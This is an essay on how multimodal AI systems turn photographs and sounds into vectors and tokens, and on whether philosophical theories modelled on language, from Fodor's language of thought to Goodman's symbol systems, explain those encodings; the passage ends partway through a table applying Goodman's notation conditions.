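# How Machines Represent Pictures, Sounds and Other Non-Verbal Content, and Whether Theories Built on Language Explain It

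## How machines turn pictures and sounds into numbers, and the terms of the debate

Many current AI systems accept photographs and recordings as well as text. Most of them are built around a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, and they convert every other kind of input into numbers that this network can process. Theories of representation, which try to explain how one thing can be about another, are mostly modelled on the sentence, with its separate words, its grammar and its names that stand for things. It is unclear how well these theories explain the way a machine represents a picture or a melody.

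Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a bicycle against a wall, together with the sentence "a bicycle leans on a wall". The model can answer questions about either. Does it represent the bicycle in the same way in both cases? Some philosophers would say yes, because they think all representation is fundamentally language-like. Nelson Goodman held that pictures and words are both symbols, but in different kinds of system. Other writers compare the machine's states to pictures or maps, or treat concepts as regions in a geometric space. A more recent proposal is that machine formats match neither words nor pictures. These answers disagree about details of processing, so it helps to follow the photograph through the machine before judging them.

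### From photograph to embeddings

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is already a set of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. The first network to process them is the image encoder. It is usually a Vision Transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from networks for text. The encoder divides the photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, so the 196 patches together still hold all 150,528. The grid doesn't follow the outlines of objects, so one patch may hold part of a tyre and some brick, and another half a pedal, whereas a sentence is already divided into words.

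Next the encoder multiplies the 768 numbers of each patch, x, by a matrix E whose values it learned in training, and adds a vector p for the patch's position: z = xE + p. The result, z, is the patch's embedding. In the smallest version of the network an embedding also has 768 numbers, by coincidence, while in the larger versions it has 1,024 or 1,280. The position vectors start out with no information about rows and columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches close together in the image had similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column, so the network had learned the two-dimensional layout from a one-dimensional list of patches.

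Attention layers then mix the embeddings. From each embedding, a layer computes three vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that patch i gives to patch j depends on how well i's query matches j's key. To compute the weights, the layer takes the products q_i·k_j, divides them by the square root of the number of entries in each key vector, and applies a softmax function so that the weights for patch i sum to one. It then uses the weighted sum of the values v_j to update patch i. Some attention heads, the units that do this mixing, draw on most of the image even in the first layers, while others draw mainly on nearby patches. After the last layer (the twelfth in the smallest version), there are still 196 vectors, one for each place on the grid, but the vector at the tyre's place now also carries information about the frame and the wall.

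### Into the language model

Converting the sentence into numbers takes fewer steps. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, here mostly whole words, and the model looks up each token in a table with one embedding per vocabulary entry. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes Gemma 4, a family of open models whose table has about 262,000 entries. The model looks up the same row for "bicycle" in every text.

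No such table exists for patches, and the encoder's vectors may have the wrong length for the language model. A small network, the connector, converts them. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) calls this arrangement of encoder, connector and language model the dominant one. In Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, the connector merges each 2 by 2 block of encoder vectors into a single token vector of the length the language model uses, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). A 14 by 14 grid would shrink to 49 tokens. The developers first trained the connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data, before adjusting the whole system. They also feed vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. In the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors simply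 took their places in the sequence "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image tokens in 15 vision-language models with their nearest neighbours among text vectors. When the neighbours came from the vocabulary table, a judging model rated 32% of image tokens as interpretable, meaning that at least one of the five nearest words suited the picture. When the neighbours were words in the context of whole sentences, taken from inside the language model, the figure was 68%. Both figures are averages over many layers, and the test was lenient, since a word also passed if it was only conceptually related to the patch or fitted something elsewhere in the image. Image tokens at the input most resembled text vectors from the middle layers, which the language model had already processed in context.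 So a patch showing part of a bicycle seldom enters the language model resembling the vocabulary entry for "bicycle", and if it resembles language at all, it is closer to a word as represented in a sentence.

A separate encoder is also optional, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has none. It takes raw squares of 48 by 48 pixels, 6,912 numbers each, and uses a single matrix multiplication to convert each square into a vector of the language model's width. It then adds the square's coordinates. The rest of the visual processing happens in the same layers that process the text.

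### One second of sound

At a common sampling rate, a one-second recording of a bicycle bell consists of 24,000 samples, each a number between −1 and 1 that tracks air pressure. Single samples are far too fine a unit for a language model. In *Neural audio codecs* (2025), Václav Volhejn of the French laboratory Kyutai trained a small language model on speech sample by sample. The model's window of 2,048 samples covered 128 milliseconds, less than one word, and it produced babble.

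A spectrogram gives a more compact description. It charts how much energy each frequency band carries in each short stretch of time. Because it is a grid, a network can process it like a photograph. The system in *AV-JEPA* (2026) cuts a spectrogram of 128 bands by 801 time steps into 16 by 16 squares to get 400 tokens. The audio encoder in the two smallest Gemma 4 models also starts from frequency bands, in chunks of 40 milliseconds.

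Neural codecs are networks that compress sound into codes and rebuild it, working directly on the waveform rather than on a spectrogram. EnCodec, which Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022) introduced in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, uses spectrograms only during training, to measure how far the rebuilt sound departs from the original. Its encoder shortens the signal 320-fold, turning 24,000 samples into 75 vectors of 128 numbers each (*EnCodecMAE*, 2023).

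EnCodec then turns the sound into tokens by replacing each encoder vector with the number of the closest entry in a codebook, a learned list of 1,024 vectors. Because the match is rough, the codec subtracts the chosen entry from the vector, finds the closest entry to the remainder in a second codebook, subtracts again, and continues. With eight codebooks, the rebuilt vector is the sum of the chosen entries, c₁ + c₂ + … + c₈, and each further codebook brings it nearer to the original vector z. Engineers call this procedure residual vector quantization. Choosing one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so eight codebooks at 75 steps a second produce 600 tokens, or 6,000 bits, for our one-second bell sound. The decoder adds up the entries for each step and turns the sums back into a waveform.

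Kyutai's later codec, Mimi, is more compact, producing 12.5 vectors a second of 512 numbers each. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026) describes how Mimi quantizes them with one "semantic" codebook and seven others, which makes 100 tokens a second. Mimi's developers trained the semantic codebook to agree with WavLM, a network for analysing speech. When Volhejn kept the semantic tokens of a spoken sentence fixed and had a language model generate the rest, the voice changed but the words stayed the same. This single listening example is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two kinds of token carry different information. According to *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026), it was still an open question whether the semantic tokens correspond to phonemes, the units of sound that linguists recognise.

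### Continuous embeddings and codebook tokens

The vehicles described so far are of two kinds. A codec token, like a text token, is one item from a finite list. An image embedding from an encoder is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and two slightly different photographs of the bicycle normally give slightly different points.

The difference in room is enormous. Picking one entry from Gemma 4's vocabulary takes about 18 bits. An image token in the smaller of two Qwen3-VL models that *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines consists of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. (Much of that room may be idle, and since computer numbers have limited precision, "continuous" is an engineer's word here and not a mathematician's.)

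Developers choose between continuous vectors and discrete codes on practical grounds. The Gemma Team's audio encoder passes continuous vectors to the language model without quantization. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) calls such image and audio vectors "soft tokens", and they sit in the same sequence as the looked-up embeddings of text. Chameleon and Emu3 instead put discrete image codes in the same stream as words, according to *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026). Other systems use both. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni receives 25 continuous audio vectors a second and also works with 25 discrete audio tokens a second from a codebook of 6,561. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes the model's first stage of training as setting up a "unified symbolic token interface" for text, vision and audio. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3.5-Omni takes in sound through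 an encoder and produces speech by predicting codebook tokens. Discrete codes are useful for output because a language model is already trained to pick the next item from a list.

Codebook tokens are not words. The number of each entry is arbitrary, so renumbering the whole codebook would not change any sound. The vector behind the number is not arbitrary, because training moves it towards the encoder vectors that fall nearest to it, and its position therefore depends on the sounds it is used to encode. The same code can also have different effects in different places. In a demonstration with small pictures of clothes, Volhejn encoded one image as the pair (4, 3) and another as (30, 3), and the shared second code altered the two rebuilt pictures in different ways.

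The sentence consists of discrete tokens only at the model's input. After one attention layer, the vector at the position of "bicycle" depends on the words before it and can take any of a vast range of values, just as a patch vector can. Anyone who claims that the model represents the sentence in discrete symbols and the photograph in some other way therefore has to specify the layer at which this is true.

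### Where the encoders' knowledge comes from

What information an embedding holds depends on training. Many vision-language models use an image encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, which learned from captions by contrastive training. This method uses two networks, one for images and one for texts, each of which outputs a single vector. The networks turn a batch of N photographs and their captions into image vectors u₁ … u_N and text vectors v₁ … v_N, and the training program computes the similarity of every image to every caption. In CLIP, it then adjusts both networks to make each image more similar to its own caption relative to the others in the batch, by lowering the quantity −log [exp(u_i·v_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i·v_j/τ)], where τ controls how much differences in similarity matter. It does the same for each caption against the images. SigLIP instead scores each image-caption pair separately as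 a match or a mismatch. The vector for the bicycle photograph moves towards the one for "a bicycle leans on a wall" and away from the one for "two dogs on a beach". This training preserves information that helps to tell captions apart, but does little to preserve details that captions leave out, such as the number of spokes. Language has therefore shaped the photograph's embedding before any language model receives it.

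Self-supervised training uses no captions. In the DINO family of encoders, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network on the same image, and the teacher's parameters are a slow running average of the student's (*Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"*, 2025). Later versions also hide some patches from the student, which must predict what the teacher computes for them. In 2020, an encoder that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained with a related method, masked patch prediction, was four percentage points behind one trained on human labels. The gap has since closed. DINOv3 was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts (*UltraBench 2*, 2026), and Siméoni and colleagues report in *DINOv3* (2025) that it clearly surpassed earlier encoders, including those trained with weak supervision. A connector can also join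 an encoder trained without captions to a language model. When Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector, captions based on DINOv2 averaged 4.4 out of 10 for quality, against 6.8 for CLIP and SigLIP.

Diffusion models produce pictures by gradually removing noise. During training, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε to a chosen degree t, giving x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where a_t shrinks from one towards zero as the noise grows. The network receives the noisy image, the degree t and usually an embedding of a caption, and learns to estimate ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise the network estimates at each of a number of steps, giving the network the caption's embedding each time. Many systems work on a compressed grid of numbers and convert it to pixels at the end. All parts of the bicycle take shape together,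 with the rough layout appearing before the detail. By contrast, models such as Emu3, which write image codes into a stream of text, produce the codes one after another.

### Vehicle, content, format, probe

Philosophers distinguish three things that the word "representation" can refer to. One is the vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) adds that only properties the system is sensitive to count as part of the vehicle. On a paper map, the vehicles are the printed shapes and colours, regardless of the paper they are printed on. In the bicycle example, one vehicle is the pattern of 196 vectors at the encoder's last layer, which does not include the chip's temperature.

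Content is what the vehicle is about, in this case a bicycle leaning on a wall. Grounding is what connects the vectors to real bicycles, and explaining it is a separate problem.

Format is the way the vehicle carries its content. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) gives the example of a photograph of a cat. One can store it as a grid of grey levels, which is convenient for computing average brightness, as a map of edges, which helps to find objects, or as the output of a cat detector, which gives the probability of a cat at each location. The subject of the picture stays the same, but different operations become easy or hard. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani build their definition on this idea, identifying formats by the computations that a system's vehicles can undergo. They also doubt that a photograph and a description ever have quite the same content. The bicycle example supports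 them, because a colour photograph of the whole bicycle can hardly avoid showing the colour of the frame, which the sentence leaves out.

A probe tests whether a piece of information can be read from a network's internal activations. The experimenter freezes the network, records its activations for many images as vectors, and trains a simple classifier on them. An early example used image GPT, a network that learned to predict pixels without labels. A linear probe on its activations identified the right category for up to 72% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The categories could therefore be recovered from the vectors, but a probe alone cannot show whether the network uses them.

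All of this concerns states inside a system. The pictures and sounds that a system produces are public objects, and what they represent depends partly on people's conventions and intentions. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani warn against explaining inner representations the same way. Inner representations are supposed to explain how a system can follow conventions or have intentions at all, so using conventions or intentions to explain their formats would be circular.

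### What a language-centred theory is committed to

A theory is language-centred if it explains representation in terms of features of language. Such theories differ in detail, but according to the strongest version, representations have five features.

1. Discrete symbols: vehicles fall into separate types that can recur, and small variations within a type make no difference. "Bicycle" is the same word in any typeface.
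2. Arbitrary links: nothing in the symbol's own make-up fits it to what it stands for. Another word would have done as well.
3. Grammar: complex representations have parts in a rule-governed arrangement, and the contents of the parts, with the arrangement, determine the content of the whole. "A wall leans on a bicycle" uses the same words to different effect.
4. Reference: the basic parts denote things, kinds or properties.
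5. Truth: the whole makes a claim, which is true or false.

A representation can have some of these features without the others, so a case that shows one does not establish the rest. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss a proposal by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp about baboons, which keep track of an intricate ranking of families and individuals. Camp suggests that the animals represent this ranking in something like a tree diagram. A tree has discrete parts that combine, but moving one individual changes all its relations at once, whereas a set of sentences would need many separate corrections. EnCodec's tokens, a machine example, have the first feature by construction. Their numbers have the second feature, but the vectors they index do not. The codec's training rewards faithful sound, and nothing in it requires a token to denote anything or a string of tokens to be true.

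## The view that all representation is language-like

Newell and Simon (1975), two founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a bold language-centred theory of machines in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that produces a changing collection of expressions. An expression consists of symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged in a physical relation such as side by side. The machine can create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. It can also carry out expressions that designate its own processes, as a computer does when it runs a program.

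In their account, an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The expression need not resemble the object, and nothing fixes in advance what a given symbol may designate. This definition is broad. When a vision-language model uses the vector at the tyre's position to answer a question about the tyre, the answer depends on how the tyre looks, so the vector arguably designates the tyre. It is less clear whether the vector is a symbol, because training has fixed which images produce it, and nobody could reassign it to a different object as a programmer reassigns a variable name.

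Newell and Simon hypothesised that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system, and that any sufficiently large one can be organised to be generally intelligent. They presented this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. If it is true, a generally intelligent network that works with photographs must contain symbols, even though its designers did not put any in.

### The language of thought and systematicity

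The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar claim about minds. In 1975 he proposed that people think in a "language of thought", distinct from any language they speak and closer to the formal languages of logic and computing. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later used the idea to argue against connectionism, which modelled the mind with neural networks. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), they accepted that both sides believed in mental representations, but disagreed with the connectionists about whether these representations have parts arranged grammatically and whether mental processes respond to that arrangement.

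A classical machine, which works on structured symbols, can infer "A" from "A and B" because it stores a formula that has "A" as a part, and a single rule detaches the first part of any such formula. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one node might stand for "A and B" and another for "A", with a link between them that training has strengthened. The first node does not contain the second, and the network can also go from "C and D" to "C" only if its training happened to cover that case.

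Anyone who can think that the dog chases the cat can also think that the cat chases the dog. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this systematicity by proposing that the two thoughts have the same parts, combined by the same rules. They made a similar argument from productivity, the ability to understand, in principle, an unlimited number of sentences. They argued that a finite mind could do this only by building the sentences from parts. According to *Systematicity redux*, connectionists therefore face a dilemma. If a network cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one.

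Part of this case has weakened over time. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that connectionists treat learning as statistical modelling, and Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, replies that such modelling has turned out to be very powerful. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. The case also has a logical gap. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, points out that showing one kind of network cannot explain a capacity does not rule out any other non-classical design.

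Maps are systematic too, because any map that can show the church north of the pub can also show the pub north of the church. Systematicity is therefore evidence that a representation has structure, but that structure need not be language-like.

### Six marks of a language of thought

Later defenders accept this. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town* (2023), do not claim that all representation is language-like. They allow that some mental representations are picture-like (a long dispute about mental imagery turns on which), and argue that language-like ones are far more common than people suppose, even in vision. To identify them they use six properties:

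1. Discrete constituents. One can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave the rest alone. In a picture of a pink square, the part that shows the colour also shows the shape.
2. Role-filler independence. "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
3. Predicate-argument structure. Applying a predicate to an argument yields something true or false, as in "Mary is tall".
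4. Logical operators, such as separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
5. Inferential promiscuity. The representations are available for automatic inference, without help from a spoken language.
6. Abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

A format may lack some of these properties and still count as language-like. The view predicts that they tend to occur together, which would be surprising if there were no language of thought.

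Much of the evidence concerns object files, the temporary representations the visual system uses to pick out and track objects. People can forget an object's colour while remembering its orientation, or remember that a book was open and forget its colour. They also swap features, remembering one object with the colour of another. If object files were images in which the same parts carried both colour and shape, it should be harder to lose or swap one feature without the other. Object files also seem to hold categories. If people see a picture of an apple on a moving object, they respond faster when the word "apple" later appears on the same object. Pairs that are merely associated, such as "bread" and "butter", give no such benefit. People also seem to store relations such as "contains" separately from the things they relate. When looking for a phone in a cup, they wrongly respond to an egg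 in a pan more often than to a book on a table.

Piccinini doubts that such results favour sentence-like representations, because discrete constituents, role-filler independence, use in inference and abstract content all occur in formats that nobody would call a language. A row of pictograms, for instance, has discrete parts. To track an object while its colour changes, the visual system must attach properties to objects, but it can do that without predicates. This reply seems right about each tracking experiment taken singly, but weaker against the clustering argument, which rests on the properties occurring together. Piccinini holds, however, that even a format with all six properties would not thereby be a language.

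Quilty-Dunn and colleagues were sceptical about deep networks for vision. They cited experiments in which three image classifiers, trained to tell circles from squares, relied on local edges and so classified circles with jagged outlines as squares, and squares made of small curves as circles. The image generator DALL-E 2 failed to distinguish "a spoon in a cup" from "a cup on a spoon". They thought such networks handled objects and relations poorly because they lacked language-like representations of them. But these are old systems, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues made no claim about what networks could never do. By 2025 Griffiths and colleagues could cite generators that readily draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, though they still reported errors in matching properties to objects. If networks come to handle relations well, the sceptics' reasoning suggests looking for symbols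 inside them.

### How vectors could hold symbols

Some connectionists dismissed systematicity as spurious. But according to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, Paul Smolensky took the challenge seriously and developed models that were meant to meet it without being classical. His tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role.

Suppose a picture has a red patch and a blue patch side by side. Let the vector for red be (1, 2) and the vector for blue be (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) whichever patch is on the left, so it doesn't show how the patches are arranged. Adding position vectors, (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, doesn't help, because the total is (5, 4) for both arrangements.

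Binding uses multiplication instead. The tensor product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, is a grid that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. For red on the left, the grid has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). For blue on the right, it has rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Adding the two grids gives a bound sum, which does depend on the arrangement:

| Scene | Plain sum | Rows of the bound sum | Bound sum multiplied by "left" |
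|---|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | (4, 3) | (1, 3) and (2, 1) | (1, 2), which is red |
| Blue left, red right | (4, 3) | (3, 1) and (1, 2) | (3, 1), which is blue |

The last column shows how a later process can retrieve what is on the left. It multiplies each row by the left role vector, number by number, and adds up the results. For the first scene, this gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. The right-hand filler drops out because the dot product of the two role vectors, (1, 0)·(0, 1), is zero.

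In this simple case red is still visible, as the first column of the grid. If left is instead (0.6, 0.8) and right is (0.8, −0.6), the grid for red on the left and blue on the right has rows (3, −1) and (2, 1), and neither colour appears as a row or column. Multiplying the grid by the new vector for left still recovers red, since 3×0.6 − 1×0.8 = 1 and 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that red is not a part of that grid. They argue that tensor products do not preserve the identity of the original elements, and so give up role-filler independence. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had attacked Smolensky's models in 1990. Hadley reports that they appealed to a principle of nomological necessity, roughly that a theory must explain why thought is systematic as a matter of law, and doubts that any other connectionist system of the time would have done better. Replacing red with green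 changes every number in the second grid, whereas on paper one can swap a word and leave the others untouched. But the change is the same whatever is on the right, since one subtracts red ⊗ left and adds green ⊗ left. For a process that only needs to find or replace the left-hand filler, that looks like enough independence. The demand that a symbol be physically present as a separate piece needs further argument.

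### Looking for hidden symbols: DISCOVER

Smolensky's scheme was a proposal for designing networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn something like it through training. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with the vector E that a trained network computes for an input. The experimenters choose the fillers, such as the letters in a list, and guess a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left. They then train a second model to approximate E by the formula W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. Training adjusts the filler vectors f, the role vectors r, and the numbers in W and b, which stretch, rotate and shift the result. The experimenters then feed the approximation to the rest of the original network in place of E and count how often the output is still entirely correct.

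The first tests used small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends, the approximations worked on average in at least 97.3% of cases for every combination of design and task, and in more than 99% for all but one. Approximations that ignored letter order failed on these tasks but worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

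McCoy and colleagues then studied seven large language models, including Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b. They approximated the vector at the full stop that ends a list or sentence, and used a separately trained decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from the approximation. The decoder made no errors on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". In GPT-OSS-20b, they also replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input with approximations, at every layer, while the model did arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence conversion. When the approximations used roles specific to each task, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below that of the unmodified model.

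The networks in these experiments received only text, not images, and most of the tasks came from fields that people have long described with symbols.

### Does approximation show use?

A good approximation is only limited evidence that a network represents symbolic structure. The approximations could have failed, since a tensor product formula can express only a narrow range of patterns, and many of the role schemes did fail. But the full-stop experiments used a new decoder, so, like a probe, they don't show whether the language model relies on the information. Although the GPT-OSS replacement does use the model's own later processing, the experimenters' program had already labelled the words with roles such as "adjective modifying the object". An approximation built from those labels may be tidier than the network's own vectors. In one test the decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences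 from GPT-OSS's vectors and 96% from the approximations. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network realises a symbolic structure with some noise. That is plausible, but some of the improvement could come from information the experimenters added through the labels.

Editing the vectors gives better evidence, because most of the information in them comes from the network itself and its behaviour changes to match the edited structure. In a sentence like "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the team subtracted the vectors for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added those for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually gave the output that fits "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

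Another test bears on the charge that tensor products lose role-filler independence. McCoy and colleagues left certain pairings out of DISCOVER's training, such as the letter C in third place, and checked whether it could still predict the network's vectors for them. If the network had a separate, unrelated code for each pairing, there would be nothing to generalise from. For nearly all the networks DISCOVER did clearly better than chance, with exceptions that included GPT-OSS on arithmetic. So the contributions of filler and role are at least partly separable in most of these networks. (The target networks had seen the pairings in their own training, so this is not a test of whether they can handle new ones.)

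A year earlier, Griffiths and colleagues had cautioned that logic may correctly describe the problem a reasoner is trying to solve even if nothing in the procedure it uses resembles a logical formula. Language models learn from text, code and mathematics, which symbolic systems generate, so it is no surprise that their behaviour fits a symbolic description. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether the procedure inside them is symbolic. The DISCOVER edits go some way towards providing the evidence that Griffiths and colleagues asked for, because they intervene on that procedure. McCoy, who worked on both papers, and the rest of the DISCOVER team conclude that networks come close to being symbol systems but do not quite become them.

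Piccinini distinguishes two kinds of language of thought that these symbols could belong to. A Classical one requires digits, which are states of a finite number of types that the system can reliably tell apart. It also requires basic operations defined over its words. A Nonclassical one mirrors some of the structure of language in continuous states. Piccinini argues that human brains have only the second kind. The distinction also applies to machines, even though a chip stores every vector as digits, because those digits encode numbers, which the chip multiplies and adds. The structure DISCOVER found in GPT-OSS is closer to the Nonclassical kind. The model uses something like a grammar, but its vectors fit that grammar imperfectly. The experiments do not show that a filler vector denotes anything, or that a bound sum expresses a claim that could be true.

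To extend the test to photographs, an experimenter would have to choose the fillers and roles. In a list of letters the fillers are obvious, but a photograph's fillers could be objects, colours or patches, and its roles could be places on a grid or relations such as "in front of". McCoy and colleagues note that the formalism also permits fillers and roles that vary continuously, though they used only discrete ones. An encoder might therefore bind a precise shade to a precise position, which would resemble grammar even though shades and positions are not words. The choice of encoder would also matter. CLIP learned from captions, so language could account for any symbolic structure in its vectors. The same structure in DINOv3, which learned from images alone, would need another explanation.

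## Goodman's view: pictures and words are both symbols, in different kinds of system

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a general theory of symbols that covers paintings, maps, musical scores and pressure gauges as well as sentences. He argued that pictures and words both refer to things and both depend on convention, but differ in how the symbols within a system relate to one another. His tests for that difference are precise enough to try on machine encodings.

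### Resemblance and denotation

Goodman rejected the idea that a picture represents a thing by looking like it, because no degree of resemblance is enough for representation. Everything resembles itself perfectly, but few things represent themselves. Resemblance also runs in both directions, unlike representation. Goya's portrait represents the Duke of Wellington, but the Duke doesn't represent the portrait. *The Density of Symbol Systems* (Guczalski, 2022) points out that two cars of the same model are almost indistinguishable, yet neither represents the other.

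Goodman also thought that representation does not require resemblance. "Denotation is the core of representation and is independent of resemblance", he wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction*, 2017). A portrait denotes its sitter as a name denotes its bearer. A drawing of an eagle in a dictionary denotes every eagle, as the word "eagle" does. Goodman accepted that many pictures resemble their subjects, but denied that this explains why they represent them. Anything resembles anything else in some respect, and in his view the system of representation determines which respects count. A painter also cannot simply copy how the sitter looks, because the same sitter is a man, a swarm of atoms, a fiddler and a friend.

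The argument from asymmetry is limited, because a symmetric relation can help to explain an asymmetric one. The word "now", for example, picks out a time by being simultaneous with it, and simultaneity is symmetric. Resemblance may not make something a representation, but it could still make a representation pictorial. Goodman rejected this weaker claim as well, partly because he was a nominalist. He held that two things are both grey because the label "grey" applies to them, so that resemblance depends on labels and cannot explain them. Readers who don't share his nominalism have less reason to reject the weaker claim. *Resemblance and Representation* (Blumson, 2014) defends the older view that pictures represent by resemblance and words by convention.

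Pictures of unicorns seem to be a problem for the view that denotation is the core of representation, because there are no unicorns to denote. Goodman replied that "picture of" has two uses. In "a picture of the Duke of Wellington" it relates a picture to a man. In "a picture of a unicorn" it only classifies the picture, which Goodman therefore called a "unicorn-picture". Unicorn-pictures and centaur-pictures are different sorts of picture even though both denote nothing. An image generator's picture of a bicycle that never existed is likewise a bicycle-picture that denotes nothing, leaving aside whether the user's intention can change that.

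According to Goodman, something is a dog-picture and not a cat-picture because of habit, as certain labels have become entrenched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) considers this the main gap in his account, since a theory of depiction should explain what it is for a picture to show a dog.

### Exemplification and expression

Some symbols refer to features they have themselves. Goodman, in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), describes a Mrs Tricias who chooses an upholstery fabric from a sample book and asks for material exactly like the sample. The shop sends several hundred pieces, each two inches by three with zigzag edges. Later she chooses a cupcake and orders enough for fifty guests, and the bakery delivers one enormous cake. The swatch was a sample of colour, weave and texture, but not of size or shape, whereas the cupcake was a sample of size and shape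 too.

Goodman called this relation exemplification and defined it as "possession plus reference". The swatch has its colour and also refers to it, while a blue car has a colour without referring to anything. A sample's use determines which features it exemplifies. If the tailor holds up the swatch to show someone what an upholsterer's sample is, it does exemplify its size and zigzag edges.

A painting can't literally be sad, but Goodman thought it could be metaphorically true that a painting is sad. A painting expresses sadness if it is metaphorically sad and refers to that feature, so expression is metaphorical exemplification. Works can also express things other than feelings, as when a building expresses movement. On this account, abstract paintings and most music can be symbols even though they denote nothing.

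### Density and repleteness

Goodman distinguished pictures from words by the structure of the symbol systems they belong to. A symbol scheme is a set of characters, such as the letters of the alphabet, and each character is a class of interchangeable marks, such as all the written a's. A symbol system is a scheme together with what its characters refer to.

A scheme is syntactically dense if it has infinitely many characters, ordered so that between any two there is a third. Goodman's example was a series of pictures of men at the same distance, starting with a tall man and a shorter one, then adding one of a height between them, and so on without end. Numerals for whole numbers are not dense, because nothing comes between "1" and "2". A system is semantically dense if the things its characters stand for are ordered in the same way, like the times that the sweeping hand of a clock can show.

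Gauges and maps can also be dense, so Goodman needed another criterion to distinguish pictures. He compared an electrocardiogram with a Hokusai drawing of a mountain, and supposed that their black lines were identical. Only the position of each point on the line matters in the electrocardiogram, but in the drawing the line's thickness and colour, its contrast with the background and even the quality of the paper matter too. The drawing is more *replete*, meaning that more of its features help to determine which symbol it is. Repleteness is a matter of degree, so Goodman saw no sharp border between diagrams and pictures.

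### Five conditions for a notation

A notation, such as a musical score, is at the opposite extreme from a picture. Players can tell from a score exactly which performances belong to the work. Goodman called everything a character stands for its compliance class. He set five conditions for a notation, of which the first two concern the marks and the other three what the marks stand for.

1. Disjoint characters. No mark belongs to more than one character.
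2. Finite differentiation. Given a mark and two characters, it is possible in theory to determine that the mark does not belong to at least one of them. If lines of every different length were different characters, this would fail, because any measurement leaves infinitely many lengths open.
3. No ambiguity. Each character has one compliance class, whatever the context. English fails, since a "cape" may be land or clothing.
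4. Disjoint compliance classes. Nothing complies with two characters, as a person may comply with both "man" and "doctor".
5. Finite differentiation of what complies. It is possible in theory to tell which character a thing complies with. A gauge that registers every possible pressure fails, and one that registers only a few separate ranges can pass.

The table shows how these conditions apply to three of the encodings that machines use for pictures. For pixels and tokens, "compliance class" here means the picture that appears on a screen.

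| Condition | 8-bit pixel grid | Codebook of image tokens | Continuous embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disjoint characters | Met | Met | Met if every stored difference counts |
| 2. Finite differentiation | Met | Met | Met, but only because computers round numbers |
| 3. No ambiguity | Met for a given screen | Fails for one token, met for a whole grid | No rule says what a vector stands for |
| 4. Disjoint compliance classes | Met for a given screen | Fails for one token, not guaranteed for a whole grid | As above |
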